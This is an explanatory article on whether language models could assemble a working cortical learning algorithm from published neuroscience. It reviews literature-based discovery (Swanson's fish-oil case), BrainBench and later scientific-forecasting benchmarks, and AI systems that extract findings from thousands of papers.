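# Using language models to find a cortical algorithm in the neuroscience literature

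## What would it mean to get a cortical algorithm out of published papers?

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. In humans, it carries out much of the processing for sight, language, skilled movement and reasoning, and it gets better at all of these with experience. A cortical algorithm would be the procedure by which it learns and computes, stated precisely enough to run on a computer. Nobody has such an algorithm, but neuroscientists have published an enormous amount about the cortex's parts, including its cell types, wiring, chemical signals and the conditions under which a connection between two neurons grows stronger or weaker. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text, often with further training in following instructions and using tools. Since 2024, researchers have shown that these models can predict the results of neuroscience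 experiments, read thousands of papers and find new equations for neural data. So it has become reasonable to ask whether they could assemble the published findings into a working algorithm, and do it sooner than human theorists, who have been trying for decades.

### The cortex, and what an algorithm for it would have to say

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) describes the cortex as roughly 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers that have their own typical neurons and connection patterns. People hope for a single algorithm because of this repetition. If the patches of cortex that handle vision and speech have much the same build, perhaps both run one procedure on different inputs. Byrnes similarly believes that the whole cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Anyone can look up dozens of theories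 about what each layer contributes, but they contradict one another. Some come with simulations, which he dismisses as toy models of no practical use.

Many people reject the idea that the cortex starts from random settings. Byrnes sketches the two sides, in what he calls a caricature, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly explicitly endorses the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, and Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who both build brain-inspired AI, would probably agree with most of it. The opponents Byrnes lists are most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, and modellers such as Joshua Tenenbaum, who think evolution supplied the cortex with specialised modules. The dispute affects how long the algorithm is. A learner that starts from nothing might fit in a modest program, while a cortex full of inherited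 modules would need each module written out. Byrnes's fallback argument is that the design of the whole brain must at least fit in the genome. That limits the design's length, but it could still be very long by a programmer's standards.

Whatever its length, a cortical algorithm has to settle its architecture, its learning rule and what it optimises. The architecture says what the units are, what each one computes from its inputs, and which units send signals to which. The learning rule says how connection strengths change with experience. The textbook example, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, is

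Δw = η · x · y

where w is the strength of a connection, Δw is the change in it, x and y are the activity of the sending and the receiving neuron, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Even this toy shows how much a program needs that an experiment may leave open. A paper reporting that connections strengthen when two cells fire together supports the general shape of the rule. It may not give η, or say how close in time the two cells must fire, or what stops w from growing forever.

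The remaining item is the objective, the quantity that learning tends to increase or decrease. Byrnes argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that the cortex builds a predictive model of its inputs and uses it to choose outputs that bring more reward. The reward comes from outside the cortex, mostly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures underneath it that register pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the same arrangement as a learning subsystem, mainly cortex, and a largely hardwired steering subsystem that determines what the first has to learn. Engineers call this general scheme model-based reinforcement learning, and Byrnes thinks the brain runs a version that nobody has invented yet. On this account, a cortical algorithm would not include a reward function, so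 the programmer would have to write one.

These items also depend on one another. A learning rule that works well in one architecture can fail in another, so a research group could get the wiring and the objective right and still have a program that doesn't learn.

### Why the algorithm and not a copy of every neuron

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Byrnes's example is an AI that writes a business plan, founds the company and grows it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. Brain-like AGI is AGI that uses the same main learning and decision algorithms as the human brain, without necessarily copying its neurons.

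The last clause matters most to people who think brain-like AGI is achievable. Byrnes makes the case with the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of thirty-odd neurons in lobsters and their relatives. Researchers have its complete wiring diagram, but after decades of electrical recording, cell biology and computer modelling, they still can't fully explain how it works. (Byrnes takes this from a popular history, *The Idea of the Brain*, and says he hasn't checked its references.) Yet the cluster produces a rhythm, and anyone who needs a rhythm in a computer program can write one in a single line of Python. More generally, he claims that a brain circuit may do something useful in a very tangled way, while the useful function itself is simple enough to understand and recode. He even suggests that the key principles of human intelligence will be easier to find than those of a microscopic worm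 with 100 neurons. A quirk in a worm neuron might be an accident, or it might help the animal in a situation that comes up once in five generations, and it would be hard to tell which. For human intelligence, there is at least a known list of abilities to explain.

This partly explains why Byrnes talks about decades when many neuroscientists talk about centuries. They may mean understanding every calculation the brain performs and how its cells carry it out, which he agrees would take centuries. He says his own optimism rests on a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" that the outline is already vaguely visible. He is less confident outside the cortex, because the brainstem and hypothalamus may hold instincts that have no tidy explanation.

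The lobster example supports his case better than the cortex would, though, because the ganglion's rhythm drives muscles, so its job is visible from outside. A middle layer of the cortex sends its output to other neurons, and the dozens of theories disagree about what that output is for. So the argument gives a reason to think a short description exists, but much less reason to think that anyone can work it out from the data.

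Byrnes's test of success follows from the same outlook. He argues that people could turn a correct and complete theory of the cortex into a simulation that does everything the cortex does, including seeing, talking, controlling a body, reasoning and inventing new sciences. A footnote adds that the simulation would also need the thalamus, the basal ganglia and other deeper structures that the cortex works with. Every existing theory fails the test, and Byrnes, who thinks brain-like AGI would be extremely dangerous, hopes this remains true until someone has a good plan for making it safe. The test is hard to dispute as a standard for a finished theory, but it gives little help in judging partial progress, because a simulation built from a theory with nine right pieces and one missing may perform no better than one built from a nonsensical theory.

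Published papers enter Byrnes's story late. Once people understand in broad outline how the brain figures things out, he expects a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers to supply the remaining tricks quickly. Getting the algorithm out of the papers by means of language models asks for more than that, because the outline has to come from the literature too. (Byrnes himself expects language models to help about as much as earlier research tools did.)

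### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

People have found new knowledge in old papers before. In the standard example, from 1986, Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers. Swanson was an information scientist at the University of Chicago with no medical degree, and he had run no experiment. All his evidence came from two sets of published articles whose authors took no notice of each other. Finding a new hypothesis by joining published findings that no one had connected is called literature-based discovery. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) recounts that Swanson called the raw material "undiscovered public knowledge".

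The reasoning has a pattern that later researchers named A-B-C. Following the accounts in *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a software tool for such searches, and in a review by Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu (2019), *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, it goes like this:

1. Start with A, Raynaud's syndrome. A few articles report that patients have unusually viscous (thick) blood, stiff red blood cells, and platelets that clump too readily.
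2. Take those blood properties as B, and search for other articles about them, leaving out any whose title mentions Raynaud's.
3. Some of these articles report that C, fish oil, makes blood less viscous, red cells more flexible and platelets less sticky.
4. Check that nobody has already connected A with C. In this case the two groups of articles neither mentioned nor cited each other.
5. Conclude that since A goes with too much of B, and C reduces B, C might relieve A.

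In open discovery, the researcher starts from A without knowing which C the search will reach. In closed discovery, the researcher already suspects that A and C are connected and looks for the B that links them. Accounts differ on which method Swanson used. *EpiphaNet* describes him moving from Raynaud's to blood to fish oil, while *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a paper on automatic ranking, says that he did not use the open method. The difference matters because a closed search begins after the researcher has made the hardest choice, which is what A and C to pair.

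It also takes more than noticing that two terms appear together. The argument depends on the direction of each relationship. Raynaud's disease goes with thicker blood, and fish oil thins it. These directions are easy to get wrong. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) reverses both, associating Raynaud's with thin blood and fish oil with thick blood. The two errors cancel, so the conclusion still follows. In a learning rule, one wrong sign would make connections weaken when they should strengthen.

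Doctors at Albany Medical College then tested the hypothesis. Their double-blind trial, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil. The investigators chilled the patients' hands in water baths and timed how long it took for blood flow in a finger to stop. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients with the primary form of the condition, which occurs without an underlying disease, the investigators could no longer set off an attack in five of eleven on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients with the secondary form, which accompanies another illness, did not benefit.

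In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, Swanson (1989) took an early report of the trial as support for his general idea. That seems fair, but the trial was small, and its p-values (0.04 for the delay, 0.05 for the patients who stopped having attacks) were close to the usual threshold. Its main outcomes were attacks and finger blood pressure, so it provides evidence about whether the oil helps, but little about whether thinner blood is the reason. The split between primary and secondary patients came from the trial and did not follow from the A-B-C argument.

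Automating the method exposed a different weakness, because it produced more candidates than anyone could test. When *Extending the mutual information measure* ranked everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's by the number of shared links, fish oil, the candidate worth testing, came 1,025th. A more sophisticated statistical measure put it at 1,512th. Thilakaratne and colleagues describe the same trouble across the field, with too many possible B's, too many C's, and ranking methods that reward similarity and so favour small, incremental discoveries. Bekhuis found that developers mostly judged their systems by whether they could rediscover Swanson's own findings, a weak test they used partly because there was no other agreed standard. With language models, the newer systems surveyed by Kastrin and colleagues can write a hypothesis as a full sentence with its context, where the older ones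 could only propose that two terms belong together. But *FIG-MAC* (2026), which presents one such system, warns that language-model approaches may still retrieve a biased set of papers and select the wrong evidence from it.

### Four different tasks

An AI system can do something impressive with neuroscience papers without being partway to a cortical algorithm. Whether it is partway there depends on which of four tasks it has done.

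| Task | In the fish-oil case | For the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving findings | Locating the reports of thick blood in Raynaud's patients | Locating every measurement of how the cells in one layer connect |
| Predicting results | Saying before the trial that only primary patients would benefit | Saying how an unpublished experiment will come out |
| Proposing theories | Suggesting fish oil as a treatment | Suggesting what a layer computes, and why |
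| Producing an algorithm that runs and passes tests | No counterpart | Writing a program that learns to do what the cortex does |

A system that can retrieve every relevant paper may still be unable to predict which of two conflicting results will hold up. Prediction is a separate skill, which BrainBench measures in language models, and it doesn't require a theory. Someone who has read ten thousand abstracts may be good at guessing how a certain type of experiment will turn out without being able to explain the mechanism. A system that produces many theories also isn't much use if the right one is 1,025th on the list.

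The biggest gap is between a theory and an algorithm. Suppose one group of papers reports that a certain chemical reaches a certain cortical layer, and another group, in journals that researchers in the first field never read, reports that the same chemical controls whether connections strengthen. Joining them gives an A-B-C hypothesis that learning in that layer depends on the chemical. A lab could test this next year, but a programmer couldn't do much with it, because it doesn't specify which connections change, by how much, or for what purpose, and the code needs all of these. Swanson needed one link to be right, while an algorithm needs a great many to be right together, including the ones that no experimenter thought worth measuring.

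Code that works doesn't necessarily predict how neurons behave, either. The single line of Python that replaces the lobster's ganglion runs and produces a rhythm, but it would be useless for predicting what any of the ganglion's thirty neurons does when an experimenter blocks one of its inputs.

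## How well do language models predict the results of neuroscience experiments?

In BrainBench, a 2024 neuroscience test, language models distinguished a study's real result from a false one 81% of the time, compared with 63% for neuroscientists. Those models are now several generations old, and the task was easier than the one researchers face when planning an experiment. Tests from 2026 use harder questions and newer models, and on one of them the models only slightly outperform experts.

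### How BrainBench works

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built the test from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists altered 200 of them, changing the results but not the background or method. They might swap the roles of two brain regions, or change "decreases" to "increases" throughout. The altered abstract had to be free of contradictions, because a careful reader could spot those without knowing any neuroscience. The test-taker sees both versions and has to pick the real one.

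Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscience experts through social media and an email newsletter, and kept the answers of 171. They dropped the others for failing obvious check questions, leaving the rating sliders untouched or admitting to cheating. The 171 had about ten years' experience in neuroscience on average, and most were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or academic staff. Each judged nine pairs of abstracts, six from the expert-made set and three from an extra set of 100 pairs made by GPT-4. They also rated their confidence and expertise on each pair. If a participant recognised a study, that answer didn't count.

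The 15 models ranged from about 7 billion to 180 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They belonged to the Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral and Galactica families, which all came out between November 2022 and September 2023. Nobody asked them to choose an abstract in words. The researchers gave a model each version separately, after a line saying that it was a neuroscientist and that an abstract followed, and measured how surprising the text was to the model. This measure is perplexity. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives a probability for every token that might come next. For an abstract X with t tokens, the perplexity is

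PPL(X) = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all the tokens. In words, one takes the logarithm of each probability, averages them, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

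The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. Suppose the log-probabilities average −2.30 per token for one version and −2.33 for the other. The perplexities are exp(2.30) = 9.97 and exp(2.33) = 10.28, so the model chooses the first. The gap is small because most of the words are the same in both versions. But if each version has 250 tokens, the difference of 0.03 per token adds up to 7.5, so the model gives the first text about exp(7.5) ≈ 1,800 times the probability of the second. This ratio shouldn't be read as the odds that the first result is true, since it also depends on phrasing. Luo and colleagues used the gap between the two perplexities to measure the model's confidence in its answer.

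### What the scores are worth

The models averaged 81.4% and the human experts 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Every model beat the human average, and the models did better in all five of the journal's subject areas, including systems/circuits and cellular/molecular neuroscience, the two that matter most for a cortical algorithm. When Luo and colleagues counted only the fifth of answers to each pair that came from the people who claimed the most expertise on it, the human score rose to 66.2%.

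The comparison is a little unfair to the humans. Participants got random pairs from across neuroscience, so a sleep researcher might have judged a paper on spinal repair. Even the top fifth included people who rated their expertise at around 50 on a 100-point scale. Specialists reading about their own narrow topic might do better than 66.2%, but BrainBench doesn't measure how much better. But no specialist covers the whole field, and assembling a cortical algorithm would require findings from many specialities.

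One way to see what a score is worth is to convert it to bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle a fair coin toss. Suppose errors are symmetric, so that the test-taker is equally likely to be wrong whichever version is real. If p is the share of correct answers, each answer carries

1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

bits. At 81.4% this is about 0.31 bits, and at 63.4% about 0.05. So a model's answer was worth about six times as much as an expert's, although it still left more than two-thirds of the uncertainty in place.

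The models' answers carry somewhat more information than this if one knows which of them to trust. Luo and colleagues sorted each model's answers by confidence into 20 equal groups and found that accuracy rose with confidence for every model, as it did for the human experts. As an invented example, suppose a model is right on 95% of the more confident half of its answers and 67.8% of the other half. Its overall accuracy is still 81.4%, but its answers now carry 0.40 bits on average. The researchers call the models calibrated in the weak sense that their more confident answers are more often right. This doesn't mean that a model can attach an accurate probability to each answer.

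A cortical algorithm would need many findings to be right together, so 81.4% accuracy looks less impressive for this purpose. If errors are independent, a model with that accuracy has about a 13% chance of getting ten such questions right, compared with about 1% for a human at 63.4%. Errors probably aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands how one type of cell behaves may be wrong about it in every question. Still, a model with this accuracy is much better suited to helping decide which experiment to run first than to replacing the experiments.

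Six of the 15 models were chat models, which are base models trained further to hold conversations or follow instructions. They did worse than the base models they came from. Luo and colleagues suspect that this training interferes with scientific inference. But the training may instead just distort the perplexities, in which case a chat model could contain as much knowledge as its base model and still score lower.

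The models also tended to fail on the same pairs as each other, and these weren't the pairs that people found hard. Across the 200 pairs, the rank correlation in difficulty averaged 0.75 between two models but only 0.15 between a model and the humans. The 0.15 probably understates the agreement, since only about five people judged each pair, which makes the human measure of difficulty very noisy. The high correlation between models is a reason not to treat their agreement as confirmation, since the fifteen models were trained on much the same papers and their answers aren't independent.

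### Could the models have got the answers some other way?

The BrainBench abstracts may already have been in the models' training data. Luo and colleagues checked this by comparing each text's perplexity with how well zlib, a file-compression program, could shrink it. If a text has low perplexity for a model but zlib can't compress it much, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address, which must appear many times in any model's training data, showed this pattern. The BrainBench abstracts didn't, but neither did scientific articles that were certainly in Galactica's training data. The researchers take this to mean that models store papers as general patterns instead of word for word. The result also means that the check could miss an abstract that appeared once in a model's training data.

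They also found that the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. If preprints had leaked into the training data, the earlier abstracts might have been easier. Their strongest evidence against memorisation came from versions of GPT-2, a small language model design from 2019, that they trained only on neuroscience papers published between 2002 and 2022, with no preprints and no BrainBench items. The largest version scored 72%. It beat the experts even though the answers can't have been in its training data, so memorisation can't be the main explanation for the models' lead. Memorisation could still account for some of the nine-point gap between this score and the bigger models' 81.4%, although those models had other advantages too.

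A second worry is that the wording of the edits gave the answers away. A person who rewrites a result may choose a slightly odd word, and a language model is very good at detecting odd words. To test this, Luo and colleagues showed the models only the sentences containing the altered results, without the background or method. If odd wording in those sentences had given the answers away, the models should have done about as well as before, but they did much worse.

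In another control, the researchers replaced much of each abstract with sentences from other papers in the same subfield. The models' accuracy fell well below their accuracy with intact abstracts but stayed above their accuracy with single sentences. So part of the benefit of context comes from reading any text on roughly the right subject, and part comes from the details of the particular study.

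These controls make it hard to explain the scores by local wording, but they are less effective at ruling out clues that come from comparing sentences. The researchers' instructions to GPT-4 for making the extra 100 pairs list mistakes from its earlier attempts, including edits that contradicted the abstract's own conclusion. People checked the final items for such mistakes, but subtler mismatches may have survived.

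The opening of an abstract can also hint at the result, and no amount of checking could remove this clue. Scientists write an abstract after they know how the study came out, and they choose the background and describe the question to fit the finding. An abstract that opens with the importance of a brain region for memory will probably report that the region did something for memory. The single-sentence control removes both this clue and the method, so it can't separate their effects. Human experts saw the same opening sentences and did much worse, so the clue can't be obvious. But a researcher planning an experiment has no such opening to give to a model, and the model might do less well with a plain description of the protocol.

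The two-option format also makes the task easier, because somebody has already narrowed the possible outcomes to the one that happened and one that an expert thought plausible. A real experiment may find no effect, an effect in only half the animals, or something that nobody had listed. Luo and colleagues present the binary choice as a first step, and hope that later systems will generate a range of possible results and judge how likely each is. Abstracts also leave out most of the numbers, so a model may correctly predict that a connection gets stronger without showing whether it can predict by how much, which a learning rule would need to specify.

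Finally, BrainBench counts the published result as the correct answer. Some published findings are flukes, and a model could score well by learning what neuroscientists tend to report. The test can't distinguish a model that has learned this from one that has learned how brains behave, and it gives even less evidence on whether a model knows the mechanism behind a result.

### How much neuroscience does a model need to read?

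If training on neuroscience papers makes a model better at predicting results, more of that training should help. Luo and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B, one of the smaller models in the test. They collected 332,807 abstracts and 123,085 full articles from 100 journals, about 1.3 billion tokens, and trained the model further on 90% of the collection to produce BrainGPT. To save computing power, they used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, equal to about 8% of the original number. Each of the two passes through the papers took roughly 65 GPU hours.

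BrainGPT scored 3 percentage points higher than the model it came from, or about six more correct answers on 200 questions. The researchers describe the improvement as significant, but their statistical test compared the perplexity of the correct abstracts before and after training. It clearly shows that the model became better at predicting neuroscience text, as expected after training on 1.3 billion tokens of it. Whether the six extra correct answers are more than luck depends on how many answers changed in each direction. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if six wrong answers became right and none became wrong, but a plausible one if sixteen became right and ten became wrong.

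The same group got a clearer answer with much smaller models. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on the same neuroscience papers in several ways. A version first trained on general web text scored 63.5%. A version trained only on neuroscience scored 63% with a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) built from neuroscience papers, but did worse with the standard tokenizer. The special tokenizer keeps whole many technical terms that the standard one splits, and about a quarter of its tokens were neuroscience terms, compared with an eighth for the standard one.

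| Test-taker | Parameters | BrainBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | | 63.4% |
| Most expert fifth of human answers | | 66.2% |
| GPT-2, neuroscience papers only | 124 million | 63% |
| GPT-2 large, neuroscience papers only | 774 million | 72% |
| TinyLlama, general text | 1.1 billion | 70.5% |
| Phi-3, general text | 3.8 billion | 82.5% |
| Average of the 15 models | 7 to 180 billion | 81.4% |

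Larger models made better predictions only up to about 7 billion parameters. Phi-3 matched the bigger models at half that size, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the quality of its training data. The plateau might mean that the models had extracted most of what abstracts can reveal about results, and that the rest depended on noise or unpublished facts. It might equally be a limit of models from 2023, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

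The 124-million-parameter model matched the experts even though a model that small can do little that anyone would call reasoning, which suggests that BrainBench doesn't require much of it. The paper concludes that statistical patterns in the literature may be enough for expert-level prediction, and suggests that many discoveries could be variations on signals already present in decades of papers. I would not go that far on the basis of a 63% score, which is closer to the 50% expected by chance than to a perfect score.

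In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, the same group (Luo, Ramscar and Love, 2024) trained GPT-2 models on twenty years of neuroscience papers reversed letter by letter, so that "cortex" became "xetroc". On reversed BrainBench items, these models did as well as models trained on the normal text. No human could learn neuroscience this way, and the researchers were mainly arguing against the idea that language models process language as people do. The finding also supports the view that BrainBench rewards a very general ability to pick up patterns.

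In that study, the backward models agreed less with humans than the forward models did about which items were hard (the correlations were 0.05 and 0.13), but this result didn't hold up. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, identified two faults in the original set-up. The forward and backward models had used different tokenizers, and the texts lacked a marker at the start, so the model never had to predict the first token. These faults matter because a text's probability is the same whether its token probabilities are multiplied from left to right or from right to left. Two perfect models should therefore give a text the same perplexity in either direction, but only if both score exactly the same tokens.

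The group corrected these faults and retrained 27 GPT-2 models, this time reversing the order of tokens instead of letters. The main finding held, with forward and backward models again doing about equally well on BrainBench. The earlier difference in their agreement with humans went away (0.12 and 0.10).

### Putting people and models together

Since people and models find different questions hard, a team of both might beat either alone. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three Llama 2 chat models and the human answers to the 100 pairs that GPT-4 had made. Each team member votes for one of the two abstracts, and the vote counts for more when the member is more confident. A logistic regression (a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome) learns how much weight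 to give each member.

Three models can form seven different teams, counting each model alone as a team. Adding a human improved all seven, although the humans were less accurate on average than the models. These teams weighted each vote by confidence. When the researchers weighted all votes equally instead, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams without one. This makes sense if the humans were sometimes sure of something the models had missed.

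The researchers chose conditions that favoured teamwork. They used the GPT-4 pairs and weaker models because the gap between humans and models was smaller there, and the others can add little when one partner is far better. The result therefore may not carry over to models much stronger than Llama 2.

The original BrainBench paper by Luo and colleagues raises a different problem with relying on such predictions. Scientists might drop a study because a model predicts it will fail. Sometimes that would save money. But when a model is confidently wrong, the literature it learned from may have a gap or an error, and an experiment that exposes this could be a breakthrough. This risk seems especially relevant to the cortex. If existing papers pointed clearly to the right algorithm, someone would probably have noticed, so a model trained on those papers may rate some of the important results as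 unlikely.

### Harder tests and newer models

We wouldn't learn much by rerunning BrainBench on current models. Its abstracts have been public since 2023, so a new model has probably read them, and the companies that sell access to the leading models usually don't reveal the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Newer tests use more recent papers, and written questions instead of perplexity.

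One of these tests, CUSP, has a separate score for neuroscience. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They built its questions from 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026, including 403 neuroscience papers. The natural-science papers came from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. For each advance, the questions ask which of several approaches would succeed, whether the advance would happen by a certain date, when it would happen, and how one might achieve it.

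On the multiple-choice questions about approach, six models averaged 64.0% in neuroscience, where guessing would give 25%. Neuroscience was among their best fields, and they averaged 48.1% in chemistry. Across all fields, on advances that came after each model's training data ended, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 53.0% and its much newer GPT-5.4 scored 79.2%. So models have become much better at recognising a promising approach since those tested in BrainBench.

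On the yes-or-no questions, however, every model was close to chance in every field. GPT-5.4 scored 49.1%, and a program that always answered "no" would have scored 57%. This seems at first to conflict with the BrainBench results, because the yes-or-no questions also come in real and altered versions. In one published example about drugs that act on opioid receptors, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "no" when asked if a study would show by December 2025 that a new kind of drug strengthens morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its side effects. It also wrongly answered "yes" to an altered version in which the pain relief didn't improve.

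The model answered "no" to the real finding partly because it thought such a specific result was unlikely to be published by that date, which helps to explain the low scores. The question depends on both whether an effect is real and whether anyone will publish it in time, and only the first matters for BrainBench. BrainBench also compares a model's responses to the two versions, so a general lean towards "yes" or "no" cancels out. In CUSP the model has to answer each version separately, and Wu and colleagues found strong leans in most of the models. The near-chance scores are therefore good evidence that models can't yet forecast scientific news, but weaker evidence that they can't predict which way an experiment will go.

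*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the experimenter's problem, because it tests whether models can predict the result of a real experiment from its set-up. It has 405 questions drawn from physics, chemistry and biology papers that appeared after March 2025, and neuroscience is one of its 33 subfields. Specialists wrote the descriptions of the experiments, so the models didn't see the original abstracts, whose opening sentences could have helped them. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, and the others require a number or a written explanation.

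Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 14% and 26%. Human experts, answering questions in their own subfields, scored about 20%. These scores aren't comparable with the 81.4% on BrainBench, where guessing would score 50%, because this test includes questions with numerical answers. If each multiple-choice question has one right answer among three or four options, guessing on those questions alone would give an overall score of 10 to 13%, only slightly below the weakest models' scores. The models' lead over human experts is a more informative comparison. It was 18 points on BrainBench but only a few points for the best models on this test, which had harder questions and better-matched experts.

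The models were also poor at identifying which results they could predict. Sehwag and colleagues had human experts and models rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. The experts' ratings did predict which questions the models would get right, so a lab could get more from these models by having an expert pick the questions than by relying on the models' own ratings.

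SciPredict's result may differ from BrainBench's, where confidence tracked accuracy in every model, because the two tests measured confidence differently. BrainBench calculated it from the gap in perplexity, while SciPredict asked the models to state it. A model's probabilities may contain information about its reliability that is missing from its stated confidence. If so, researchers who can only use a model through a chat window can't use one of BrainBench's most useful findings.

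SciPredict also tested whether background information improves predictions. When experts selected relevant facts from earlier papers and added them to the question, accuracy rose by about 3 points on average. When the models wrote their own background notes first, most of them did worse than with no notes. Adding the models' notes to the experts' selection rarely helped. This is a bad sign for using language models to find a cortical algorithm, because a system that assembles one from the literature would have to choose for itself which findings matter.

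Explanations seem to follow a similar pattern. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain why a planned change to a machine-learning system should work, then measured whether the explanation improved forecasts of what the change would do. These were computer experiments, far from neuroscience, but researchers can run hundreds of them and check every forecast. In one set of 72, adding the explanation reduced the difference between repeated forecasts by 64.5%, while an explanation borrowed from a different case reduced it by 59.1%. Neither made the forecasts noticeably more accurate, so someone who saw only that the forecasts had become more consistent could easily have mistaken this for knowledge.

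In a separate check, the researchers wrote explanations themselves for cases where they knew the mechanism. These explanations did reduce the error, by 2.6 percentage points, so the forecasting model could use a good explanation when a person supplied one.

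## How reliably can AI systems extract and combine findings from thousands of papers?

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that reads about 1,500 papers in a run of up to 12 hours. Scientists checked a sample of its statements and found that 82% of those drawn from the literature were accurate, but only 58% of those that combined several results into an interpretation. Finding a cortical algorithm would require combining results, so the lower figure matters more here.

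*Data science opportunities of large language models for neuroscience and biomedicine* (2024), by Danilo Bzdok and colleagues, made an early case that language models could summarise vast amounts of research and so connect groups of neuroscientists who rarely read each other's work. McGill University's *New paper argues that Large Language Models can reveal breakthroughs* gives their example, in which a model specialised in genetics and another in brain imaging work together to find drug candidates, while a neuroscientist directs them and checks the results. Bzdok accepts that scientists may not always understand the mechanisms behind what the models find. A drug can be useful without that understanding, and a cortical algorithm might also work without it, but every step of the algorithm would have to be written down.

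Bradley Love, one of the researchers behind BrainBench, describes a promising case in The Transmitter's *How neuroscientists are using AI*. Michael Schwarzschild of Harvard Medical School discovered a possible biomarker for Parkinson's disease, then learned that studies from the 1980s and 1990s had hinted at it. Love's models correctly picked Schwarzschild's finding as the most likely result. But Schwarzschild had already made the discovery, so the models only had to recognise it, whereas Swanson had to come up with the idea of using fish oil himself.

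### The steps, and where they fail

Designs differ, but most literature systems do roughly the following:

1. Search for papers, by keyword or by following citations from a few papers that a person has chosen. This can miss work from another field that uses different words.
2. Retrieve the full texts and pick out the passages that bear on the question, since a model can take in only so much text at once. Paywalls block many papers, and the system may pass over the paragraph that matters.
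3. Extract claims as structured records, such as "cell type A excites cell type B, in slices of mouse visual cortex". The model may leave out the conditions or attach a finding to the wrong experiment.
4. Put the records in a shared store that all the system's agents can search. The store becomes misleading if one cell type appears in it under two names, or two cell types under one.
5. Synthesise, which means having a model read many records together and write a conclusion that none of them contains. The conclusion may go further than the records justify.
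6. Cite a source for every statement, so that people can check it. The source may not support the statement, and a model working from memory may invent one.

Later steps rarely correct errors made in earlier ones. If the search misses a paper, the synthesis can't use it, and once a misread result is stored, it looks just like a correct one.

### How much of the literature gets through

*Neural circuit function inference with LLMs* (Yin and Cardona, 2026) describes LLantia, a system that collects published findings on what each type of cell in the fruit fly's brain does, and counts what the system lost at each step. Flies have no cortex, but researchers have a complete wiring diagram of the fly brain, with a standard list of about 9,000 cell types, so they can measure how much of the brain the findings cover.

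| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers found through citations, starting from 114 chosen papers | 20,126 |
| Papers that passed the relevance filters | 3,665 |
| Papers that the system could download | 1,966 |
| Statements about cell function in those papers | 9,766 |
| Statements matched to a cell type on the standard list | 2,058 |
| Cell types covered | 411 |

The first drop is mostly deliberate, because the citation search brings in many papers unrelated to fly neurons. The later drops lose relevant papers. The system couldn't download 46% of the relevant papers, which Yin and Cardona attribute to paywalls. A lab with the right subscriptions could recover many of these, since LLantia also accepts files a user has already downloaded.

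Names caused a bigger loss, as 79% of the extracted statements matched no cell type on the list. Some papers use synonyms, such as MBON-α'1 for the cell type listed as MBON15 in the wiring diagram, and the researchers had to compile a list of synonyms by hand. In other experiments, the genetic tools affected several cell types at once. LLantia skips these experiments because it would otherwise credit each type with something that perhaps only the group does. A better language model could resolve more synonyms, but it couldn't work out which cell type in a group was responsible if the experiment never separated them.

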